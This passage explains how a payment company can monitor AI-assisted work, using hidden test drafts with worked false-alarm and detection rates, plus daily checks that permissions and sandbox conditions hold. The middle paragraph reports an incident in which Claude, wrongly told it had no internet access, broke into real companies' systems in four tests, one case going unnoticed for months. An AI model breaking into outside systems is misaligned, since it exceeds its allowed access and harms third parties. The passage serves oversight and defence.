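Test drafts hidden in the clerks' queue can quickly reveal a large change in the clerks' miss rate. Suppose the clerks handle 200 drafts a day, including two test drafts, and the company investigates if they miss at least three of ten test drafts. If the true miss rate is still 5%, about 1% of groups of ten will trigger a false alarm. If a new model has raised the rate to 50%, the company has a 95% chance of noticing within five working days, but if the rate has risen only to 10%, the chance is 7%. Routine monitoring will take months to find small changes, so they call for a larger test before the update.

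Some changes are mistakes that nobody records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. In four cases it broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

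A small program that tried to open an outside web page before each test would probably have revealed the connection much sooner. The payment company can check the conditions its rating depends on in the same way. Every morning, before the clerks start work, a program could try to edit the register with the agent's password and to release a payment without the rule's approval. If either attempt succeeds, the company should stop all payments to new accounts until it finds out why.
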